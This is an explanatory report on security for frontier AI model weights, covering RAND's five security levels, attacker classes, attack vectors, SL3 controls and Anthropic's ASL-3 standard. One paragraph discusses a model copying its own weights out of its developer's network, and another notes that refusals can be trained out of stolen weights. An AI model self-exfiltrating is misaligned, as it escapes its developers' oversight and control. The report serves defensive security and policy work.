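# Security levels for protecting AI model weights, and how far they have become an expected standard

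## Model weights, why they are protected and who might steal them

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training, and they encode what it has learned to do. A large language model turns a user's text into numbers, then performs billions of multiplications and additions with its weights to produce the next fragment of text. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the most capable of their time, spend enormous sums to produce one good set of weights. Anyone who copies that set can run the model without the developer's controls. Security specialists use the term exfiltration for taking weights out of the systems where the developer means to keep them.

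In May 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published five security levels for protecting model weights, each defined by the strongest attacker it is likely to stop. Developers and European regulators have since used RAND's terms, which raises the question of whether the levels have become a standard that outsiders can expect developers to meet.

### The file and its copies

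The largest version of Meta's LLaMA, a language model from early 2023, had 65 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, a common format, that makes about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. The leading models of the time were bigger. RAND (2024), relying on outside estimates, put the weights of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, in the terabytes. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat that he spent almost half his time thinking about how to protect "that one file", which was about a terabyte. These figures date from 2023 and early 2024, and RAND expected frontier models to grow substantially.

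The size of the weights helps the defender, because terabytes of data take time to leave a network and somebody may notice the transfer. The model's architecture (the arrangement of layers into which the weights fit) is so much smaller that, as RAND pointed out, an engineer could memorize it.

In practice, the weights exist in many copies, and an attacker needs only the least protected one. During training, the computers save the weights at intervals so that a crash does not wipe out the whole run, and each saved version is a working model, though a less finished one. Researchers load copies to test them or train them further, and staff use unreleased versions in their own work. To serve the public, the developer loads the weights onto many servers at once, often in data centres that belong to a cloud company. OpenAI (2023) stated that it did not distribute the weights of its most powerful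 models outside OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, which still leaves two companies' staff and buildings to secure.

A developer that offers a model to the public also can't use the simplest defence, which is to disconnect the machines running it from the internet. But hardly anyone who uses the weights needs to read them directly, so the developer can put them behind an interface that accepts prompts and returns answers but provides no way to copy the file. This is one reason RAND considers weights easier to protect than architecture, which many engineers must know, or training data, much of which comes from public sources.

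### Why theft is worse than misuse

Customers of OpenAI and Anthropic use closed models by sending prompts through an application programming interface (API) and receiving outputs (Fortune, 2025). The developer can train the model to refuse some requests, use a second program to screen prompts and answers for signs of harm, and close the accounts of customers who repeatedly make harmful requests. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on other machines, where the developer cannot monitor its use or cut off access.

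RAND listed only two things that someone with stolen weights would still need. One is the architecture, which the thief might infer from the structure of the weights. The other is computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At that price, a million words cost under seven dollars. RAND cited estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The prices are from 2024, and the thief would have to rent or own specialised hardware to run a model of that size, but would still avoid nearly all of the expense.

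Training builds refusals into the weights, so a stolen copy initially keeps them, but further training can remove them. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what its models can do, Anthropic (2023) conceded that this could "almost certainly" be done for less than 1% of the original training cost. On the GPT-4 figure, that is less than $780,000, which a well-funded criminal group could afford. Anthropic therefore judged how dangerous a stolen model would be by its underlying knowledge and abilities, not by how it behaves with customers. Although a developer can quickly patch a fault in its own service, it cannot patch or recall a stolen copy.

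The oldest reason to prevent the theft of weights is commercial. Weights embody the data, computing and research that went into them, and a rival who obtains them gets the benefit for nothing. If only commercial interests were at stake, each developer could decide for itself how much risk of theft to accept, as firms do with other trade secrets. But a stolen model might also harm members of the public, who have no say in the developer's security budget. Anthropic's policy gave the example of a model that could enable the production of weapons of mass destruction if a malicious actor stole it. Clinton told VentureBeat that the company worried much more about powerful models spreading to such people than about losing intellectual property.

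The national-security reason for protecting weights concerns states. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) predicted that future models could "upend economic and national security affairs", and argued that developers should therefore protect them far beyond normal commercial practice. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, told VentureBeat in late 2023 that existing models did not worry him, but that he found it "eminently plausible" that models would have significant national-security importance within two years.

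Some experts thought the worry was overdone. VentureBeat quoted a policy brief by researchers at Stanford and Princeton, including Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, which called the evidence that openly available models add to existing risks "quite limited". William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, said it was too late to control weights because people knew how to train models and good ones were already free. Clinton agreed that the open models of the day did not pose the biggest risks. The two sides therefore disagree less than it seems, and mostly about the empirical questions of how far the best secret models are ahead of the free ones and whether that lead includes dangerous capabilities. If a free model can do the same harm six months later, guarding the leading one delays that harm by six months. The delay may be very valuable if defenders use it to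 develop vaccines or fix software, for example, but is worth little otherwise.

Open-weight models, whose weights the developer has published for download, fall outside the subject of this report. RAND observed that once anybody can download a copy, there is no value in guarding a particular one. For these models, the decision that matters is the developer's earlier choice of whether to publish. The same company can have both open-weight and closed models. Mistral, the French developer best known for open weights, also sells closed models. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, the same month it promised the White House that it would protect its unreleased weights.

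### The possible thieves

Opportunistic hackers look for easy ways in, such as a reused password or a server that has missed an update. They need little money. RAND mentioned a $180 USB cable that gives its owner remote control of the device it plugs into. Competent routine security should stop most of these hackers.

Criminal groups can pick a target and keep attacking it. The more capable ones may find or buy a zero-day, a software flaw that the vendor doesn't yet know about or hasn't fixed, which leaves even fully updated machines exposed. Anthropic's 2023 policy classed hacker groups, terrorists and industrial spies as "non-state attackers", but excluded about ten groups that Anthropic believed had the resources or backing of a state.

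Insiders are harder to stop because their jobs require access. Insider threat covers people with legitimate access and attackers who have taken over such a person's account or device. Outsiders can also bribe or blackmail an employee, or get an accomplice hired. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They disagreed considerably about what the most capable attackers could do, but generally agreed that the risk from insiders was significant. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* likewise warned that recruiting insiders is an attractive option for anyone after valuable material. In *Frontier Model Security*, Anthropic proposed two-party control, which works like a vault that needs two people with two keys. Nobody has permanent access to the critical systems, and an engineer who needs to get in asks a colleague for time-limited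 access and gives a reason.

States can do all of this at once and fund it year after year. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* reported warnings from senior American officials, including Paul Nakasone, then head of the National Security Agency, that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models. RAND cited press reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 alone, and an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on such work. Many of the national-security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. The lack of a publicly known theft by a state is therefore weak evidence that none has happened.

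The last possible thief is the model itself. A model that writes and runs code inside its developer's network might copy its own weights to a machine outside. Such a model resembles an insider because it starts inside the network's outer defences. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) placed a model that could "self-exfiltrate under current prevailing security" in its highest risk class. Anthropic had written three months earlier that even the next class of models would probably fail to get past simple security measures, and OpenAI reported that outside testers had found early versions of GPT-4 ineffective at replicating themselves. Those judgements were about the systems of 2023 and are no guide to later ones.

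### Leaks and promises before May 2024

The two best-known losses of the period did not involve sophisticated attacks. In the first, Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers it approved case by case, and in early March somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, copies spread quickly by torrent, a method of file-sharing in which downloaders pass pieces to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Fortune (2023) repeated *Vice* magazine's judgement that no major technology firm's proprietary model had leaked to the public before. Meta defended its release strategy, but Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought the company had ended up in the worst position, with a model still fairly closed to the general public but "accessible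 to every malicious actor that seeks it out".

The second leak came in late January 2024, when an unknown user posted a model called "miqu-1-70b" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Users noticed that it came close to GPT-4 on one test. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that the model was his company's. He told the public, as quoted by VentureBeat, that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked an old model in compressed form. He did not ask Hugging Face to take it down, but left a comment suggesting that the poster might consider attribution.

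RAND counted these leaks as one case, "and arguably two", of a leading model leaking irreversibly. They are good evidence that a leak is permanent and that a developer's security depends partly on its partners, since both companies had already given copies to outsiders. They are poor evidence about break-ins, because neither company was guarding its model as a dangerous secret, and Meta itself gave away the successor to its model four months later.

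In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House (ANSI, 2023). *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) committed them to treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property", limit access to people whose job requires it, run a programme for detecting insider threats, and store the weights in an "appropriately secure environment". These commitments covered only models more powerful than any then released. The insider-threat programme had to match the protection a company already gave its most valuable trade secrets, so a company that protected those poorly could meet this commitment and still protect its weights poorly.

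Anthropic's policy of September 2023 was more specific, because it named attackers. For its current models Anthropic promised defences against opportunistic ones. For the next, riskier class it promised that non-state attackers would be unlikely to succeed and that states could not steal the weights "without significant expense". It drew the accompanying list of measures from RAND's report, then still unpublished. (Anthropic has revised the policy repeatedly since, reaching version 3.4 in July 2026.)

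Also in September 2023, the British government asked the leading companies for their safety policies ahead of a summit on AI safety. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* announced the replies in late October. In its reply, OpenAI cited outside audits of its security controls and regular penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in. The government's own guidance set out eight kinds of security practice. An American executive order issued that October, since revoked, required developers of certain powerful models to tell the federal government who held the weights and how they protected them. In December, OpenAI said in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* that it would keep security "appropriately tailored" to prevent the exfiltration of high-risk models.

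By the end of the year, an outsider could read that one company was introducing two-party control, another had passed an audit, and all seven restricted access by job, but could not tell from this whose weights a competent criminal group could steal. Anthropic at least named the attackers it had in mind, though it put no figure on "significant expense". The problem persisted a year and a half later, when OpenAI (2025) reported on its White House pledge and cited "significant investments in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards", a phrase that fits almost any level of protection. In 2024, RAND complained that companies, governments and the public had no shared understanding of how a list of security measures translates into actual security, and it built its five levels to provide one.

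## The RAND report of 2024 and its five security levels

RAND presented its five security levels (SL1 to SL5) in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which it announced in its newsletter on 30 May. Each level pairs a class of attacker with a list of measures that should stop it. These pairings rest on expert estimates of how capable different attackers are, which routes they could take to the weights, and which attackers could manage each route. A claim that a developer has "reached SL3" is only as reliable as those estimates, some of which are much firmer than others.

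### Five classes of attack

The report's main source was interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight in senior security jobs and six in other senior posts, and four more had previously worked at such organisations. The rest were six government specialists in information security, six prominent people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. More than half had therefore worked at frontier companies, which was probably unavoidable, since few outsiders know how researchers handle weights from day to day. But it also means that many of the people who judged whether a control was worth its cost worked for companies that would have to pay for it. RAND stressed that not every expert supported every conclusion.

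With the experts' help, RAND sorted attack operations into five classes by operational capacity. Each class includes all the abilities of the classes below it. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprinted the definitions unchanged.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What the attackers start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing in place, no access to the target |
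| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; insiders have far fewer resources but significant access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, including specialists in spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover and the interception of communications |
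| OC5: top-priority operations by the top such institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access that took decades to develop |

The classes rate individual operations rather than the organisations behind them, so a skilled criminal group counts as OC2 when it attacks many companies at random and as OC3 when it spends months on one. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. The same state can therefore be an OC4 attacker to one developer and an OC5 attacker to another. A developer can't easily find out which it faces, because that depends on how badly the state wants its model.

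Money is not always the main difference between attacker categories. The budget rises a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 but only tenfold from OC3 to OC4, where attackers also gain the powers of a state.

Some attackers are hard to place on this scale. The definitions are based on people, months and dollars, so a model that copies out its own weights doesn't clearly fit any category. Most of the analysis of states also assumes a foreign government working in secret. RAND conceded that developers would have a significantly harder time in countries whose intelligence services run operations on their own soil. The dollar figures also date from 2024, and if AI tools now let one person do the work of ten, an attacker on an OC2 budget may be able to do some of what the table assigns to OC3.

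### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND then listed 38 attack vectors, the separate techniques that can bring a thief closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover familiar hacking methods: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials such as passwords, undermining the access control system, and bypassing that system altogether, for instance through a forgotten copy with weaker protection. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers to customers. The other four are unusual access to data or networks (reading a computer's electromagnetic emissions, for example), physical access to machines, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion. At the extreme, the list includes an armed break-in and a military takeover.

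RAND looked for evidence that attackers had already used each attack vector somewhere. Where it found none, it accepted a vector if most of the experts who commented thought it nascent but likely, or if several testified to real cases that had never become public. The documented cases are often mundane. Thieves got into the American retailer Target through its heating and ventilation contractor. The attackers who breached LastPass, a password manager, began by exploiting a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, although a fix had been available for more than two years. Heavy spending on software security does not protect a developer against a bribed technician, so the levels have to cover all nine categories of attack at once.

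The experts then scored each vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 per cent, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 per cent. This is the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with SL1-grade security. If the vector is the defeat of a particular defence, the experts assumed that the company had that defence. An operation succeeds if it makes direct progress towards the weights, even if the thief still has other steps to take. The experts based each score on the most capable actor in the class and considered whether the attackers would accept the cost and the risk.

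These numbers look more precise than they are. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of figures, so RAND used what it called a conceptual "center of mass" of their opinions. It disregarded an expert's score only when existing evidence directly contradicted it, as when an expert called an attack infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out. Experts agreed far more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. Most agreed that nobody really knew how feasible the AI-specific vectors were.

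### How a control gets its level

RAND used the scores to assign controls to security levels. A control that blocks a given attack vector first appears at the lowest level whose corresponding class of attackers scores above 1 on that vector.

As an invented example, suppose the list included parcel tampering, in which attackers intercept a replacement drive on its way to a data centre, alter its built-in software so that it will later leak data, and send it on. The control is for technicians to check the software on every new drive before installing it. Say the experts scored parcel tampering 1 for OC1 and OC2, 2 for OC3, 4 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. OC3 is the lowest class with a score above 1, so the check is first required at SL3. It is also required at SL4 and SL5, because each level includes all the controls of the levels below.

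If the score for OC3 had been 1, the check would have moved up to SL4. But a score of 1 can still mean a chance of almost one in five, and RAND noted that the odds rise when many operations of the same class try. If each has a 20 per cent chance, five independent attempts give a 67 per cent chance of at least one success. The real risk to a developer at SL3 should be much lower, because the score covers only one step of a theft and the assumed victim is a weakly protected company. Still, when a level's list omits a control, some attackers in the matching class may be able to exploit the gap.

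The rule was also only a starting point, and the final lists did not come from a formula. RAND revised them in repeated rounds with the experts, partly because controls affect one another and partly because a good defence has backups.

Bribery, for example, is an attack vector that scores 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. The jump at OC3 matches the security levels, where a programme against disloyal employees first appears at SL3.

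Eight of the 38 vectors score 1 for every class up to OC3 and more than 1 for OC4 or OC5. Under the rule, measures aimed specifically at these eight appear only at SL4 or SL5. One of the eight is candidate placement, in which an intelligence service trains people to be strong applicants for sensitive jobs, sometimes long before it has picked a target organisation. RAND's examples include Kim Philby, who rose through British intelligence while working for the Soviet Union. Another is organisational leverage, in which an adversary invests in a developer or gives it grants, and later uses the developer's dependence to force it to give access. Both vectors score 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, and the SL4 list includes the vetting of investors.

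RAND suspected that many companies had not thought about these eight vectors at all. The vectors also mark a limit of SL3. An SL3 system should stop an employee who turns against the company, but it is not expected to stop someone who was already a spy when they applied for the job, although the background checks at SL3 might catch a careless one.

### The levels and what each one adds

| Level | Definition | Main additions to the controls | Independent security layers |
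|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Can likely thwart amateur attempts (OC1) | Multifactor login, access logs, antivirus software, a yearly internal review | No number set |
| SL2 | Can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts, meaning attacks of moderate effort or with no particular target (OC2) | Weights only on servers and never on laptops, hardware security keys, outside penetration tests, a response team on call at all hours | No number set |
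| SL3 | Can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3) | Interfaces that resist copying, caps on how many people have access, an insider-threat programme | Two |
| SL4 | Can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing (protected hardware that hides the weights even from administrators), vetting of investors | Four |
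| SL5 | Could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations by the top institutions of that kind (OC5) | Storage on a completely isolated network or in purpose-built devices, armed guards, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence | Eight |

RAND words its definitions of the highest levels more cautiously. A system at SL4 "can likely" stop most of the attacks it faces, while a developer could only "plausibly" claim this for SL5. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

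Many controls become stricter from one level to the next. At SL1, staff devices normally receive software updates within two weeks. At SL2, they must install security updates within seven days, and at SL3, they must install critical security updates within two days.

The step from SL2 to SL3 adds protection against a different kind of threat, insiders, which SL2 does not address. RAND called insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. An SL2 developer may therefore have excellent defences against outsiders but very little protection against a disgruntled engineer.

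### SL3 in detail

At SL3, defenders have to assume that an attacker already has an unexpected advantage, such as an employee's access, a zero-day, or more hours spent studying the system than its builders put in. The controls listed for this level, called the SL3 benchmark, are therefore meant mainly to leave such an attacker as little as possible to target.

The developer keeps the weights in a small number of centrally managed places, and researchers cannot freely make more copies. Machines that hold the weights or their encryption keys are not used for less secure work or shared with the cloud provider's other customers. At least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints separate the servers from the street. Guards sweep the premises for intruders, perhaps every hour, and for unauthorised devices, perhaps every month.

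The main difficulty is letting researchers do their jobs without letting them copy the model weights. RAND suggested three arrangements. One is for the security team to approve a fixed set of functions that are hard to abuse, such as one that takes in text and returns text. These functions need to be chosen carefully, because an employee could copy the whole model by repeatedly calling a seemingly harmless function that reads a single weight.

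Alternatively, researchers can run any code they like on a machine that limits how much data comes back out. RAND's illustrative limits include a total of less than 1 per cent of the size of the weights per year, and a quota of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with a hard cap of perhaps 50 accounts. A single researcher on that quota would need more than 80 years to extract a one-terabyte model. But the two limits do not fit together well, because 50 full quotas come to 600 gigabytes a year, or 60 per cent of that model. An attacker who had taken over all 50 accounts could extract it in 20 months. Thieves may also need to extract less data, because a model can still perform decently with each weight stored in four bits. RAND therefore told developers to assume that the effective size is a tenth of the actual size or less, which reduces the 20 months to two or less. Taking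 over 50 accounts unnoticed would be difficult, and RAND offered the numbers only as suggestions. Still, a developer that adopted the quota without checking the total would have much weaker protection than a 1 per cent limit would provide.

The last arrangement is a sealed room in which engineers can run and see anything, but the computers have no outside connections and nobody may carry storage devices in or out. This suits the most open-ended research but is expensive to scale up. RAND noted that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for studying how models work internally, satisfy none of the three arrangements because they give full access to the weights. SL3 therefore requires researchers to change their tools as well as complete more security training.

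The benchmark also allows at most 100 people to run their own code under an output limit, 50 to use the sealed room, and 20 to make copies. Nobody has permanent access, and outside services have no access at all. Two people must approve every change to sensitive code. Copying the full weights, for example to set up a new data centre, requires several approvals each time, including one from a key executive.

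Background checks cover every employee, and anyone with access to the weights or to sensitive systems goes through extensive screening every six months. Staff learn how to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cited a US Department of Defense study which found that, in almost 40 per cent of cases that ended with an employee's conviction, people had noticed something worrying before the arrest.

An elite outside team then tries to break in, using a substantial budget, the system's design and code, and an employee's login. The developer's own security team must have at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of the workforce, whichever is larger. The lists are rough in several places, and this is one of them, since at a company with more than 2,000 employees, 5 per cent exceeds the figure of about 100 in the SL4 benchmark. At least one member of the team needs hands-on experience with attackers as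 skilled as those of a capable state. The benchmark also includes decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights that sets off an alarm when somebody opens it, though many of the experts considered decoys ineffective.

Finally, an SL3 system has two independent security layers. RAND counts layers as independent if each should keep the weights safe even when all the others have failed completely. Testers attack each layer separately, and if one fails, they count the whole system as failed. A firewall and a password check that rely on the same login server would count as one layer, because whoever controls the server can defeat both. The two layers are meant to withstand the occasional zero-day. OC4 and OC5 attackers have many more zero-days, so SL4 has four layers and SL5 has eight.

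RAND put insiders and criminal gangs in one class because robust defence against either costs about the same, though the measures only partly overlap. The SL3 benchmark includes both sets of measures, so a developer worried only about gangs would not need all of them.

### An outcome or a list of controls

RAND defines SL3 as an outcome, namely that criminal syndicates and insiders will likely fail to steal the weights. People also use "SL3" to mean the benchmark, the list of controls that RAND estimated to be the minimum for that outcome. A developer can implement every control on the list without achieving the outcome, or achieve it without implementing them all.

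A company could put every item on the SL3 list in place and still have its model stolen by a disgruntled researcher. Its security team might review the functions through which researchers use the weights and certify them as hard to abuse, while both the team and the outside testers overlook a way of combining harmless-looking outputs to reveal the weights. An auditor working from the list would still pass the company.

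A start-up with ten security staff and no public service might keep its only copy of the weights in a sealed room that six people may enter, always in pairs. It would fail the benchmark on the size of its team alone, and it would also have no decoys. Yet a criminal gang might well find it a harder target than a large company that passes. RAND allowed for such cases by distinguishing a developer that consistently falls short of the experts' expectations from one that reaches similar goals in a slightly different way.

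The two meanings require different evidence. An auditor can check controls by reviewing documents and settings and interviewing staff. A claim about outcomes is a prediction about attacks that mostly haven't happened yet, and the best available test is to pay skilled people to attempt them. If they fail, that is encouraging, but it covers only the attacks they tried. RAND also did not put a percentage on "likely" in its definitions, so two honest assessors could disagree about whether the same test results show that a system is at SL3.

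If criminal groups learn a technique that only states used to have, a system that stopped them last year may not stop them this year, even though its developer still meets the benchmark. RAND expected the lists to need corrections for reasons like this, particularly in their AI-specific measures. A developer that claims a level should therefore say whether it means that it can stop that level's attackers or that it has implemented the list, and if it means the list, which version.

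### Where the experts agreed and where they split

The experts largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2, which consist mostly of good industry practice applied without gaps. They differed over the details of SL3. Some wanted it slightly stricter or slightly looser overall, and others wanted to add or remove a few measures.

Experts disagreed much more deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would already suffice against every attacker, including states, which would make most of what SL4 and SL5 add a waste of money. Others held that no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation, in which case the protection SL5 is meant to provide is impossible. RAND's upper levels are a compromise between these positions, which cannot both be right, and the disagreement is hard to settle with evidence because the most advanced attacks are secret. The SL4 and SL5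 benchmarks therefore deserve much less confidence than the lower ones, even though the report presents all five in the same format.

Experts disagreed in particular about how many people should be allowed access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the developer cut the number drastically, for example to the low tens. Others replied that such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or not worth the drawbacks. The SL3 caps fall between these positions, allowing up to 20 people to copy the weights and up to 100 to run code on them. RAND argued that better interfaces make this dispute much less important, because 100 people who cannot copy the weights may pose less risk than 10 who can.

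The experts also disagreed about limits on output. Supporters called them an incredibly useful tool that would barely affect legitimate work, while opponents thought they would be ineffective and would severely harm that work. More generally, the controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those with large drawbacks for productivity, collaboration and company culture. The experts disagreed about both the drawbacks and the benefits. Those from AI companies were best placed to know the drawbacks, but also had the strongest interest in avoiding them. The report does not break the answers down by profession, so readers can't tell how far the disagreement followed employers' interests.

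The experts overwhelmingly agreed that modern, well-built security foundations matter a great deal, because without them a security team can't see or control what happens on its own network. They also overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights, although it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. They agreed more about which measures belonged on each list than about which ones mattered most, which makes it hard for a developer that can't afford everything at once to decide what to do first. RAND generally advised getting one level's controls working well before paying for the next, but starting early on higher-level measures that take years.

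### Why use fixed levels at all

General cybersecurity frameworks had been moving away from fixed levels. The best-known American one, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) Cybersecurity Framework, guides each organisation to define its own requirements. This approach makes sense when organisations differ widely and each mainly bears the consequences of its own mistakes.

RAND argued for security levels partly because companies, left to themselves, can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what it takes to stop a given attacker. One may think that multifactor login and antivirus software will keep out organised crime, while another thinks that the same goal requires sealed rooms. The public shares the risk from a stolen model but cannot tell which company is better protected. Frontier developers also resemble one another more than a hospital resembles a bank, so one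 list of measures can fit them reasonably well. RAND placed its benchmarks closer to narrower standards with more concrete requirements, such as those for industrial control systems and encryption hardware, than to general security frameworks.

The levels filled a gap in the companies' frontier safety policies of 2023, which tied a model's capabilities to the kinds of attacker it needed protection from but, as RAND observed, did not yet set out concrete plans for security measures. The levels also gave policymakers a way to discuss security with a company that cannot responsibly reveal how its defences work. An official can learn from the label "SL3" roughly which attackers a company expects to stop, while an attacker can learn almost nothing from it about the specific defences. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a short summary by the security firm of co-author Dan Lahav, names security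 teams and policymakers as the intended users and calls the benchmarks "preliminary".

RAND warns that an overly prescriptive list can draw a company's attention away from its particular weaknesses and towards passing the test. The report therefore describes its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", meant to inform a security team's decisions without replacing them. Where the SL3 benchmark borrows measures from NIST's rules for government contractors, RAND repeats that this does not make it a standard. The levels also don't specify which protection a given model needs. They describe what it would probably take to stop a class of attacker, and somebody else has to decide whether stopping that class is necessary. A company or regulator that treats SL3 as an obligation, as some later came close to doing, is adding a judgement that RAND deliberately left out.

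### What the levels do not cover

The five levels concern the theft, copying or imitation of weights. They do not cover sabotage of a model, such as secretly altering how it behaves, or harmful use by paying customers. They also do not cover architecture, training data or source code, except where protecting the weights also protects them.

The most important omission is probably what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper to build. Stolen weights give a thief one working model, but a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, if the thief has the computers, data and engineers to use it. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given performance about every eight months.

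RAND published a separate five-level scale for these insights on 20 July 2026. Its insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, use the same five classes of attacker. The evidence came from a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and follow-up interviews, with 20 participants in all. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors, most of them carried over from the weights report. Six are new, mainly because people can pass on an idea by talking. They include shoulder surfing, former employees who take their knowledge with them, and skilful questioning that draws out a secret. Workshop participants said that an idea as valuable as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak in casual talk at a party.

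A research insight may fit in two sentences, so it can be stolen faster than a terabyte file of weights and cannot be kept behind a guarded interface. The insight levels therefore rely mainly on compartments, which limit how much any one person knows. At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments with lists of authorised people, and ISL4 adds encryption that separates one compartment from another. At ISL5, nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and the measures extend to travel restrictions and living quarters on site. As with the weights, the experts agreed about the lower levels but not the upper ones. According to the report, some participants from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were necessary or worth the money, while most of those with intelligence backgrounds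 considered them essential for defending against states.

The new scale supplements the old one. To protect its insights at a given level, a developer first has to meet an appropriate level for its weights, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. The two levels can differ. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that aims for the fourth level for its weights but only the second for its insights, because it judges that attackers are more likely to target the weights.

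## Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 Security Standard, which lists the kinds of attackers that its defences should stop from stealing the model's weights. This is still the most explicit public claim by a developer to have met such a standard. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, a term from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The claim is not about RAND's levels, and ASL-3 has no fixed relation to RAND's SL3.

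### The trigger and the text

In version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic set Capability Thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A model crosses the threshold that mattered for Opus 4 if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic must then meet a deployment standard against misuse by customers and a security standard against theft. Neither standard is much use alone, because someone blocked by the service could look for a stolen copy instead.

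Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 crossed the threshold. But *Activating ASL-3 Protections* says the company's policy also required the stronger safeguards when it had not yet determined that a model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic had made that determination for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Opus 4 did clearly better on weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. After launching Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had already decided to put its next top model under the stronger protections, partly to get practice before it needed them. It called the step precautionary and kept open the option of returning to ASL-2.

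Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) includes the standard in full. The standard requires security measures that make Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". To show this, Anthropic must map the threats, follow established security frameworks and extend them where necessary, plan audits and independent testing, and document how any partner that hosts its models meets the same criteria.

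The standard mainly describes an outcome rather than a list of controls. Anthropic moved towards this approach in version 2.0 of the policy (October 2024), which replaced specific safeguards with broader requirements so that the company could adapt its safeguards as it learned more. The drawback, as with "likely" in RAND's definitions, is imprecision. Anthropic put no figure on "highly" or "most", and it decides for itself whether the evidence is good enough.

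### How the controls should stop a thief

Anthropic considered six routes of attack. In four of them, an attacker gains access through employees' devices, suppliers, physical intrusion or coercion, or the cloud systems that host the models. The other two are turning limited access into wider access and getting the data out. The company reported more than 100 new controls against these routes and described four in some detail.

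Under two-party control, which Anthropic had proposed in 2023, an employee who wants access needs a physical security key and a colleague's approval, and the permission expires automatically. A thief who has taken over one account must therefore still deceive or recruit someone else. Temporary permissions also leave the security team with less to watch. The control is much weaker against an authorised engineer with a plausible reason for access, because a colleague would normally approve the request.

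Limits on outbound data, which Anthropic calls egress bandwidth controls, could give defenders more time to respond to a theft because model weights are such large files. Anthropic has not published its limits, but a one-terabyte model would take about 22 hours to leave a network at 100 megabits per second, and about three months at one megabit per second. If the thief first compressed the model to a tenth of its size, as RAND told developers to assume, those times would fall to roughly two hours and nine days.

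Anthropic regarded these limits as its most experimental control and described them as preliminary. It expected that removing the weights undetected would become very difficult "over time", which implies that this was not yet the case when it activated the standard. The work had already been useful because it forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

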